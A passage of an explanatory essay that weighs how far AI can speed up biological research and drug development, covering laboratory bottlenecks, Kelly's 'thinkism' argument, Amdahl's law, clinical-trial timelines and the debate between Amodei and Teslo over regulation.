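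The experiment also shows that testing takes most of the time once design is fast. Claude's longest session took two days, but one of the laboratories then needed almost three weeks to test 1,260 designs. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* presents that pace as quick. Even if design had been instant, a round of design and testing would still have taken almost three weeks, and a binder is only the first step towards a drug.

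In Anthropic's smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5 analysed raw instrument data to check a chemical's identity and purity. It took 23 minutes and put the purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33 percent. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on work on a typical spectrum. This was a single sample, but much of the delay came from someone being busy with other work, which is a common kind of delay that AI could remove.

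### AI systems that propose experiments

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes between proposing an experiment, carrying it out, and confirming the result, which headlines tend to conflate. AI systems have made the most progress with proposing experiments.

Google's Co-Scientist uses AI agents that suggest hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five from its top thirty, and three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish. In a harder test, the system could suggest only compounds with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three, and one worked. It killed one type of leukaemia cell at a very low dose, but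 two of the other three types took a higher dose to kill than non-cancerous cells did.

These are good success rates for such small experiments, though specialists had filtered the ideas first. A third, more striking test used a research team's unpublished discovery of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Given a little background, Co-Scientist ranked the team's explanation first within two days. However, only the team's experiments had shown that the explanation was right.

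Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, automates more of the research cycle. Ghareeb (2026), in *Robin*, describes how the system proposed drugs for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, then analysed the laboratory results and suggested follow-up experiments. People did the laboratory work. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers acknowledged that the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a move that astonished experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go.

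A few systems also carry out the experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden connected language models to a robot called Eve, creating a system that could choose questions about baker's yeast, run experiments to answer them and revise its hypotheses. Yeast is cheap and grows quickly, which makes it about the easiest organism for such experiments. In *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) reports that the researchers expect such systems to assist scientists for now, not replace them. People would still set priorities and interpret the results.

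No system has yet done everything Amodei's virtual biologist would do. This is consistent with his forecast, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when such an AI exists.

### How far success in mathematics carries over

Mathematics is the field where AI has come closest to doing a researcher's whole job. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and by August 2026 AI was solving several a month, according to Anthropic. Some had been open for decades. Together with the year's proofs of long-standing conjectures, these solutions support part of Amodei's case: important discoveries were waiting for someone able to make them, and in mathematics extra intelligence was enough to do so.

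A mathematician needs no laboratory, though, and a computer can check the proofs. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biology is slow, costly and only "partially informative".

In mathematics, an AI can succeed even if nearly all its attempts are wrong, but a laboratory that can test a thousand ideas a month needs an AI that is right far more often. Training is also harder in biology. Developers can reward a model for millions of correct proofs, but the reward for a biological prediction would come weeks later and might reflect a contaminated sample. So AI's skill in biology could lag behind its skill in mathematics for some time, even if much of the underlying reasoning is the same.

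*BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. It tested how well eight leading AI systems plan routine laboratory work, using 65 tasks in molecular cloning, which means assembling pieces of DNA into a ring that cells can copy. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 30.6 percent of its attempts, and the others succeeded in between 8.6 and 22.2 percent.

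In 50 of the tasks, the AI had to write a complete laboratory procedure, which a simulator then graded. Astra's procedures worked 27 percent of the time, but when given ten attempts at each task, it solved 72 percent of them at least once. If it could run its own attempts through the simulator, it could discard the failures without any lab work. In a real laboratory, a mistake in a cloning plan may not show up for days or weeks. How well the AI performs would therefore depend heavily on whether it has an easy way to check its work.

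Some errors persist across repeated attempts. In one task, AI systems had to propose a set of DNA constructs to test how cells read a particular gene. Of the 39 sets they submitted, 38 had four constructs exactly right, but none included a fifth, the control that would rule out a rival explanation. Knowing which explanations to rule out is a large part of the job Amodei wants a virtual biologist to do.

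### Transforming biology without AGI

David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, doubts that general AI is the right tool. In an interview reported in March in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), he said that current models are "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they learn from human language. He estimated that predicting protein structures is perhaps a thousandth of the kind of problem drug companies face.

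The cloning results, from seven months and several models later, suggest he still has a point. But the binder experiment suggests the weakness matters less when a general model can use specialised ones. Claude ran ten different structure-design programs and chose among their results, rather than working out protein shapes in words.

Ricks would rather build many narrow models, each trained on biological data for one kind of prediction. Others are already building such models. In May, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, released open models that predict protein structures and design new binders. If enough narrow models worked, drug discovery could become much faster before any machine could do everything a biologist does. Medicine might then change radically without AGI. That could be a large part of a singularity in Kurzweil's loose sense of the word, and it would be hard to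 say whether AI or biotechnology had caused it.

A model that designs proteins wouldn't drive an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't help anyone train a better AI. General AI would probably also take over the building of narrow models, and Amodei lists better successors to AlphaFold among the first things he would expect from it. Whether people or AI built them, a thousand narrow models would need roughly a thousand databases as good as the Protein Data Bank. Most of those databases don't exist yet, and filling them would take experiments.

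## Why biological experiments take time

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticised the belief that intelligence alone can solve scientific problems in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He called this belief "thinkism" and argued that it is the main mistake in forecasts of a sudden singularity.

Kelly sees nothing to stop people from building machines as smart as themselves, and probably smarter, perhaps long before 2045. But he disputes a scenario in which a new superintelligence takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design proteins a few hours later. It then emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly expects "not much" to happen on the first day.

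Part of this scenario has since come true, since Claude can design proteins in a day or two. Kelly's argument is about delays like the weeks of testing that followed, and it has three premises:

1. Biologists don't yet have the data they need. Nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading everything ever published on the subject, because the answer isn't in there.
2. Getting the data takes experiments, and an experiment on a living thing runs at the living thing's own speed. A cell's metabolism doesn't speed up because the person studying it is clever.
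3. Simulations don't remove the wait. A computer model of a cell may run very fast, but researchers have to test it against real cells before they can trust it.

Kelly concludes that AI would speed up discovery, and he hopes the effect would be significant. But he thinks a problem as hard as ending death would still take many generations of experiments on living organisms.

*The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter version on The Technium, adds that science depends on imagination and perseverance as well as intelligence, and that people can supply these. The addition weakens the case, because an AI that never tires has more perseverance than any graduate student, and the argument from time works just as well without it.

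### How long cells and animals take

The first three rows of this table show typical times for work with cells, taken from *Levers for Biological Progress* by Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press. The figures for animals are rough.

| What researchers wait for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria to divide | 20 minutes |
| Human cells to divide | 1 day |
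| DNA to be copied and put into cells | up to 1 week |
| Mice to produce a new generation | 2–3 months |
| Mice to live out their lives | 2–3 years |
| Rhesus monkeys to live out their lives | about 25 years |

Growing a million cells from one takes twenty doublings. Bacteria complete them in under seven hours, while human cells need almost three weeks.

Some of these times could get shorter. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* takes. McCarty estimates that faster bacteria, or a way to copy DNA without living cells, would take a day or two off many experiments. This would be useful because almost every molecular biologist copies DNA.

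Experiments on animals are harder to speed up. A researcher who wants to know whether a drug makes mice live longer has to wait for the mice to die. Jacob Kimmel, co-founder of the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer, a publication about AI, that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of a primate's lifespan. Two American studies of whether eating less makes rhesus monkeys live longer began in the late 1980s, and some of the monkeys were still alive more than 25 years later. The studies' first survival results conflicted, and repeating either study would take another 25 years. Researchers can use shorter-lived animals, such as killifish that die of old age within months, but results in fish are less likely to apply to people than results in monkeys.

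Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes the same point about disease in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026). She writes that researchers can't study a disease faster than it progresses in human bodies, just as extra engineers can't speed up a pregnancy.

Javorsky also argues that cancer research has never been short of intelligence. She cites estimates that medical knowledge doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while cancer mortality barely moved. Neither claim is convincing. Doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year, which might describe the volume of medical data but can't describe how much anyone understands. *Machines of Loving Grace* says the cancer death rate has fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades. The number of deaths can still stay high because the population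 is growing and ageing.

She argues more convincingly in an interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, that there are already more trained scientists than laboratory places and funds for their experiments. Adding more thinkers to such a field might only lengthen the queue for equipment.

### The data nobody has collected

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, tried to quantify Kelly's first premise in August 2026. She estimates that a fuller model of cause and effect in human biology would need about a thousand times as much data as exists today, according to DeepTech's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026).

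Koller is mainly concerned with data that show what causes a disease. If a protein is unusually common in diseased tissue, it may cause the disease, or the disease may cause it. A drug that blocks the protein would help only in the first case. To find out which is true, researchers have to intervene, for example by switching off the gene for the protein, and see how the cells respond. The largest collections of cell measurements cover hundreds of millions of cells, but researchers observed most of these without altering them. California Life Sciences' *Causal Graphs* estimates that experiments that altered human cells and measured their gene activity have covered no more than a few tens of millions of cells. Koller's company once found a promising drug target with AI, then dropped it because the data behind it didn't show that the target caused the disease.

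*Sources & Evidence*, Deep Phenotype's companion to Koller's essay, describes some of the essay's figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the round thousand is presumably one of them. Koller also runs a company that produces this kind of data. But even if the gap were several times smaller, it would still be large. If the amount of data doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years and a hundredfold increase nearly seven. A monkey's lifespan is fixed, but more money could shorten this delay, because a thousand laboratories could alter a thousand sets of cells at the same time.

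Measuring a cell often kills it, which is another problem that more laboratories wouldn't solve. To see which genes a cell is using, researchers usually break it open and read its RNA, the working copies of its genes. They can do this to thousands of cells at once, but they can't measure the same cells again the next day. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a tumour sample resist a drug on Monday, and half of those in a second sample resist it on Friday. Some cells may have become resistant during the week, or vulnerable cells may have died, leaving a higher proportion of resistant ones. Researchers can't tell from the two samples which happened, though the two explanations might call for different treatments.

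### Why old laboratory data are hard to use

AI may struggle to find what it needs in the records of past biological experiments, because they can be scattered and disorganised. *Transformer*'s reporter, who trained as a neuroscientist less than ten years ago, learned to write surgical measurements in an ordinary notebook and store other results in specialised programs on very old computers. The reporter also quotes the chemist Derek Lowe, who says of the drug industry's piles of data that "we don't know how to clean this stuff up and categorize it".

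Even if records were tidy, they could still omit details that affect the results. Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), by the physician David Shaywitz, explains that two laboratories can do what looks like the same experiment, with the same type of cell and the same dose, and get clearly different results because of some detail that neither thought worth recording. If an AI pools the two sets of results, it may mistake the difference for a biological effect.

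McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, on a project in his laboratory that kept failing. The team needed six months to discover that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket in one of the dishes and interfering with a reaction. If they had published their results before then, the data would have contained no record of the gasket.

Cancer researchers have a more basic problem. McKenna (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, finds that they have plenty of data, but it is scattered across databases that often can't be combined, partly because the databases use different terms and formats. AI could plausibly help a lot here, since matching terms and formats is work with text. But it can't recover a measurement that nobody took, and an AI that learned from the literature would also learn its wrong findings and might repeat them. Javorsky says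 that up to 70 percent of biomedical findings fail when other researchers repeat the experiment, though the true share probably varies a great deal by field.

### Robots at the laboratory bench

Robots already do some repetitive laboratory work well. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using only 23 billionths of a litre of each.

Other work is much harder to automate. A robot in a car factory can repeat the same movements all day, but according to Kimmel, bench work involves many small decisions based on faint signals. A person handling a mouse pup adjusts to its wriggling, and a person placing an electrode can feel when it has gone in wrong. *Transformer* predicts that robots will need years, if not decades, to do these things, even if robotics advances at superhuman speed. Rodriques thinks a useful robot would also have to pick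 up a dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

This limit is less fundamental than the time a cell takes to divide. An AI can direct human technicians until the robots improve, and nothing in biology prevents better robots. But trained technicians are expensive and scarce, which for now limits how many experiments an AI can run.

Koller also warns that running experiments faster in automated laboratories only leads researchers to the wrong answer sooner if the measurement they are trying to improve has little to do with whether patients get better.

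### What faster thinking can save

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a job:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that was sped up, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments. In each round, the researchers spend four weeks analysing the last result and planning the next test, then wait four weeks for cells to grow. The project takes 80 weeks, and thinking takes half of that, so p is 0.5. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, and the project takes about 40 weeks.

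| Change, added to those above it | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 + 4 | 80 weeks |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 10 | 0.04 + 4 | about 40 |
| AI needs half as many rounds | 5 | 0.04 + 4 | about 20 |
| Cells grow in half the time | 5 | 0.04 + 2 | about 10 |

Once thinking is 100 times faster, making it instant would save less than three more days over the entire project. Halving the number of rounds would save 20 weeks, so a superintelligence would be most useful to this project if it could learn more from each round.

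The formula fits Kelly's argument well, but it describes a fixed amount of work and doesn't predict how many rounds a project needs. Most replies to Kelly are about reducing the amount of work.

### Fewer rounds, more experiments at once

*Think Twice* lists four ways to speed up experimentation: do each experiment faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand. That is a guess, but the number of protein designs a laboratory has to test has already fallen more than a hundredfold. Because a laboratory can test many designs at once, this probably saved more money than time. To save a lot of time, AI has to reduce the number of serial steps, where each step depends on the result of the last.

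A laboratory can sometimes save time by running extra experiments. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each experiment needs four weeks of cell growth, and each has two possible results that determine which experiment comes next. Running one experiment at a time would take ten experiments and 40 weeks. If the laboratory instead started each experiment together with both of its possible successors and ignored the one it didn't need, it would finish two rounds every four weeks and complete the project in 20 weeks with 15 experiments. Preparing for every possible sequence of results would take 1,023 experiments but only four weeks.

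A virtual biologist with a large budget could do a lot of this, but only where it could predict what each result might be and what to try next, and nobody would have planned for the gasket. The approach also doesn't work if an experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mouse.

*Think Twice* also argues from history that intelligence is scarcer than Kelly allows. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight was in 1783. People can overlook an invention for a very long time, but anyone who thought of a balloon could test it in an afternoon. The paper's other main example is the Second World War, when it estimates that innovation was three or four times as fast as before. It lists radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear power and general-purpose computers, none of which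 had to be tested by waiting for an animal to age.

The reply is most persuasive about how much biologists need to know. Kelly assumes that ending ageing requires a detailed understanding of how cells age. *Think Twice* points out that repairing the damage faster than it builds up, much as Aubrey de Grey proposes, might be enough and could take far fewer experiments. Doctors do use treatments that nobody fully understands, but someone would still have to show that the repairs made people live longer.

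The reply goes too far with its example of minds that run ten million times faster than ours. Such a mind would experience about 770,000 years while waiting four weeks for cells to grow. It could plan its next experiment thoroughly, but it would still have to wait for the result.

### Better instruments and human tissue

New instruments can make each round more informative. Live-seq uses a very fine pipette to draw a little fluid from a living cell, then reads the RNA in it. The cell survives, so researchers can sample it again. In the tumour example, they could see whether individual cells had become resistant. Biologists at the California Institute of Technology have engineered cells to send out packages of their own RNA, which researchers can collect without touching the cells. McCarty thinks people could build tools like these without AI, but that AI would probably help them do it sooner.

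Better laboratory models of human tissue might do even more. Javorsky says that 97 percent of treatments that cure mice fail in people. Months of mouse experiments can therefore reveal little about patients. She recommends greater use of organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells that reproduce some features of an organ. If organoids predicted a drug's effects better than mice did, researchers could skip many animal experiments, and they could grow thousands of organoids at once. But human cells divide no faster in an organoid than elsewhere, and an organoid leaves out most of the body. A breast tumour, for example, sends signals through the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer's arrival, and an organoid of breast tissue alone can't reproduce that process.

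Many biologists would like to replace some experiments with a virtual cell, a computer model that predicts how a real cell will respond. Javorsky thinks biology is too complex to compute from basic physics, and says simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even with graphics chips covering the Earth. But a useful model doesn't have to follow every atom. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from patterns in known structures. A virtual cell could work in a similar way if it had enough data, as Koller argues. In 2024 McCarty wrote that biologists often couldn't predict whether a plant gene inserted into *E. coli* would even produce a working protein.

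Kelly is right that people would have to test such a model against real cells, but they wouldn't have to repeat the test every time they used it. *Think Twice* argues that once experiments have confirmed part of a model, an AI can rely on that part at full computer speed. That seems correct as long as the model is used under conditions close to those someone has tested. New drugs often fall outside those conditions because they are meant to do something to a cell that nobody has done before.

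### The delay and the number of projects

Amodei accepts much of Kelly's argument. He thinks experiments involve a delay that thinking can't remove, and that researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn things they can't deduce. But he also expects a very large number of projects to run at once, which would let more of them finish each year even though the delay still limits how soon each one can finish.

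A project in the five-round version of the example lasts about 20 weeks, so a laboratory that runs one at a time completes 2.6 a year. A thousand such laboratories complete 2,600 a year, but none has a result before week 20. Amodei's tenfold estimate for biology depends on there being many important discoveries that can be made in parallel.

The delay matters more where researchers do have to wait. In ten years, they could complete 26 successive 20-week projects, each building on the last. They could complete only three if each project had to follow mice for three years, and none if it had to follow monkeys for a full lifespan. Amodei concedes in a footnote that medicine might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he forecasts without anyone yet knowing that it had.

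A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei concedes too much, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable. That doubt is reasonable for many of them, since people have found ways around bottlenecks before. It is less convincing for ageing and other slow processes, where the result researchers want to see takes years to appear. They would need an early measurement that reliably predicts that result, and they would have to wait for the result at least once to show that the prediction holds.

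### Why AI research can go faster

In each of Kelly's examples (cancer, ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics), researchers have to wait for something in the physical world. AI research needs experiments too, and researchers who are short of chips also have to wait. Thinkism would be a mistake in AI research too if it meant that AI could improve itself by thinking, without testing anything.

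AI experiments run on computers, so better software and chips can shorten them, but neither makes a human cell divide sooner. AI experiments also give quicker and clearer results. Koller notes that a programmer learns within seconds whether code runs, whereas a drug developer may wait years to learn whether an idea about a disease was right. Training a new model is one of the slower steps in AI, but at three months each, ten models trained one after another would take two and a half years, compared with 20 to 30 years for ten mouse lifespan studies that each build on the last.

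Amodei similarly expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but expects the physical world to limit what it achieves in other sciences. So Kelly's premises can all be true without preventing an intelligence explosion, though they are a stronger argument against a singularity that starts in biology.

Kelly told his readers that they needn't worry about a singularity in their lifetimes, but his argument supports that only if a singularity has to include the medical advances. The argument does count against Ray Kurzweil's hope of escaping death. Kurzweil was then taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 97, when he expected superintelligence to cure death. An AI could far surpass human researchers by then and still not have the results of its first monkey study.

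## Clinical trials and the record of AI-designed drugs

A treatment that works in cells and animals may still fail in people, and finding out takes years of clinical trials. Any medical route to a singularity would include this wait, whether the treatment raised intelligence or slowed ageing. AI can already shorten some of the laboratory work that comes before trials. How much sooner patients benefit depends largely on whether AI can shorten the trials too.

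### What each phase tests

Companies normally test a new drug in three phases before applying for approval. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Phase | People | What it tests | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work, and its side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
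| 3 | 300–3,000 | Whether it beats the alternative, and safety in a large group | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

In a typical Phase 3 trial, researchers randomly assign some patients to the new drug and others to a placebo or the existing treatment. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. Without these precautions, researchers might credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

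Multiplying the FDA's pass rates for the three phases gives an overall success rate of about 6 percent. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, puts it at about 10 percent. Her average pass rate for Phase 3 is 57.8 percent, about twice the FDA's, so the two sources evidently cover different sets of drugs.

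Late failures cost the most. According to Santoro (2026), the average cost of a study rises from about $4 million in Phase 1 to $13 million in Phase 2, and a Phase 3 study costs $20 million or more, often much more. He puts the cost of bringing one drug to market at roughly $2.6 billion, most of which pays for trials and for the drugs that fail in them.

### Eroom's law

The number of new drugs approved per dollar of research has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" because Moore's law describes rapid progress in computing, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. According to OpenAI, drug development costs have doubled roughly every nine years. At that rate, a dollar buys about a hundredth as much drug development after sixty years.

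Over the same period, biologists learned to make human proteins in bacteria, read whole genomes and test huge numbers of compounds by machine. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) treats this progress as a rough stand-in for intelligence and argues that if more scientific ability were enough, drugs should have become cheaper to develop.

The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. A new drug has to improve on existing ones, so the task gets harder as medicine succeeds. Regulators now also demand more evidence. Costs might have risen even faster without the new tools. Most of those tools sped up the search for candidates, while AI could reduce the number that fail in patients by improving our understanding of disease. Still, the physician David Shaywitz points out in Timmerman Report that if AI reverses the trend, it will have done something that several very important technologies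 did not.

The decline has eased in the last decade. Teslo attributes this partly to better prediction, for example from genetic evidence that a protein is involved in a disease. But companies also shifted towards cancer and rare diseases, where regulators often accept less evidence because patients have few other options. That shift would raise the number of drugs per dollar even if nobody had become better at developing drugs for heart disease.

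### A better drug and a faster trial

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Patel had just remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A trial takes as long as it does because researchers have to satisfy regulators, recruit patients, treat them, and wait for the disease or the side effects to develop.
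2. These steps take about as long for a good drug as for a bad one.
3. So a better drug is more likely to pass, but it doesn't pass much sooner.

Her test case is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it in rats by removing the ovaries, and a drug that protects the rats' bones usually protects women's bones too. As a result, 83.7 percent of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed. Drug developers in most other fields would welcome an AI that predicted results this well.

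Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. To win approval, a company has to show that its drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare even among people at high risk and depend partly on factors such as how often someone falls. A Phase 3 trial therefore enrols 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years, and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Teslo thinks this cost has driven investors away.

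If perfect prediction meant that every Phase 3 osteoporosis trial succeeded, the same number of trials would yield only about 1.2 times as many successful drugs. For the average disease, which has a Phase 3 success rate of 57.8 percent, they would yield about 1.7 times as many.

Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. The FDA accepts quick measurements in place of long-term results nearly always for blood cancers and about half the time for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment. By the study's estimate, bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent, partly because the company can sell the drug for longer before its patent runs out. If AI makes drug design cheap but trials stay slow, investment will therefore tend to go to diseases where trials can produce quick results.

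Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 years in the laboratory and then 7 in trials.

| What changes | Years before trials | Years in trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Laboratory work goes ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Laboratory work is instant | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the trials speed up, to twice their old pace | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Laboratory work goes ten times faster and trials take one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

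By Amdahl's law, making laboratory work ten times as fast makes the whole programme only 1.6 times as fast. According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis expects a similar speedup, with AI cutting development from 12 years to 8 within a decade.

If a drug made researchers smarter and they then designed a better one, each cycle would include seven years of trials. Ten cycles would take at least seventy years, compared with two and a half years for ten AI training runs. The researchers could skip the trials and take each drug as soon as they made it, but then, like Pearce's biohackers, they wouldn't be able to tell which changes had helped.

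### Surrogate endpoints

A clinical endpoint is an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival or fractures. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker measurement that regulators accept instead because it predicts the clinical endpoint. For example, doctors can measure bone density in minutes, and a treatment can raise it long before a trial has recorded enough fractures to show whether the treatment prevents them.

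Researchers took 12 years to make the case to regulators for using bone density in osteoporosis trials. Teslo blames the delay mainly on organisational problems. The data were scattered among companies that had run separate trials, and no company had much reason to pay for a measurement that its competitors could use for free. The approval process was also long and unclear. AI could combine the data and look for patterns quickly, but somebody would still have to persuade the companies to share them.

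A surrogate can also be wrong. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to precede many sudden deaths. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo. A commenter on Teslo's Asimov Press essay worried that companies would advertise drugs based on surrogates without checking whether patients benefited. Teslo replied that she would accept some ineffective drugs if patients got more good ones overall.

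Treatments for ageing are the hardest to test, because the clinical endpoint is death. Suppose 2 percent of healthy fifty-year-olds die within five years, and a treatment cuts that to 1.6 percent. A trial would need about 35,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, it would show only that fewer people died in their early fifties, not whether the survivors would live to 110.

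A good surrogate would remove most of this wait, and the ageing clocks in the rentosertib trial are candidates. But regulators would probably want at least one trial long enough to show that treatments that lower the age a clock estimates also make people live longer.

### Amodei on large effects

Amodei's best reply is that trials are slow partly because most drugs don't work very well. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to design more effective drugs, which can be tested in smaller trials because their effects are easier to detect, and which can qualify for faster approval.

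The statistics support him. To compare two equal groups, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each. Here p₁ is the share of people who suffer a fracture on the existing treatment, and p₂ is the share who suffer one on the new drug. The 7.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. Suppose 3 percent of people on the existing treatment break a bone during a three-year trial.

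| Share of those fractures the new drug prevents | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 25% | About 14,200 |
| 50% | About 3,100 |
| 90% | About 700 |

If a drug is good enough, a company could also keep the trial large and finish it much sooner, which is a problem for Teslo's second premise. For example, if 14,200 people took part and the drug prevented 90 percent of fractures from the first day, the trial would need only about eight weeks of follow-up.

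The Covid vaccines, which Amodei cites in *Machines of Loving Grace*, are a real example of fast clinical trials. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine in late July 2020, planning to enrol tens of thousands of volunteers. By mid-November, 170 volunteers had caught Covid, of whom 162 had received the placebo and 8 the vaccine. The FDA authorised emergency use in December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The trial was fast partly because the vaccine's effect was very large and partly because there was a pandemic. Volunteers caught the disease within weeks, governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. Few of these conditions apply to osteoporosis or Alzheimer's disease.

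Safety also limits how small and short a trial can be. About 3,000 people have to take a drug for a trial to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. In the 700-person trial, only 350 would take the drug, so the trial would probably miss that side effect. An eight-week trial of any size would miss a harm that took three years to appear. A regulator might reasonably accept the risk of undetected harm for a drug that cured a fatal cancer, but would be less likely to accept it for one that healthy people would take for decades to slow their ageing.

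Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that some people call AI-designed, shows how little time a drug's large effect can save under today's rules. In its two main trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. With a difference that large, about thirty patients would have been enough to show that the pill worked. Its developers identified the compound in 2020, and the FDA expects to decide whether to approve it in early 2027.

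### Amodei and Teslo on regulation

Amodei doesn't expect better drugs alone to solve the whole problem. He estimates that a drug usually takes 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. Without reform, he writes, AI will "simply jam or overload this system". He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need to accept computer methods in place of some tests. An AI might predict whether a drug is toxic well enough to make tests in several animal species unnecessary, or choose the dose so that a trial doesn't have to try many. Researchers could also recruit fewer people by using the records of earlier patients as a comparison group. He also wants new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases that destroy brain cells.

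Regulators can move faster when they choose to. In July 2026, the FDA approved a cholesterol pill from Merck unusually quickly under a voucher programme that *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill* (Fidler, 2026) describes as controversial. The voucher shortened the FDA's review of the results, but Merck still had to run the trials. The commissioner who created the programme has left, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans hard to predict. *AI in Medicine* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026) argues that if a company uses a model to support an approval, regulators should check the model against what happened to real patients, not just against other models.

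Teslo agrees with Amodei about reform, but her proposals are more immediate. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the United States, the company must also apply to the FDA before starting. People in the industry told her that Australian trials start about twice as fast. She wants the American system to work similarly for most ordinary drugs.

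She disagrees with him about what AI can do before such reforms happen. She argues that an AI would need far more data from patients to predict their results with near certainty. Those data come from trials, so the models can't improve faster than the trials finish. She accepts that researchers can stop a trial early if a drug works overwhelmingly well, but doesn't think this will happen often enough to speed up medicine in general.

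A reader at Asimov Press objected that Teslo had today's AI in mind, whereas Amodei means AI at least as capable as the best researchers. The reader suggested that such an AI might grow replacement organs to test drugs on, or invent a method nobody has thought of. The reader also argued that if every patient with a chronic disease were healthy by every measure a few months into a trial, nobody would insist on fifteen more years of study. Teslo replied that even John von Neumann would not have been better at discovering drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The reader answered that von Neumann helped develop the computer, which has contributed to many drugs.

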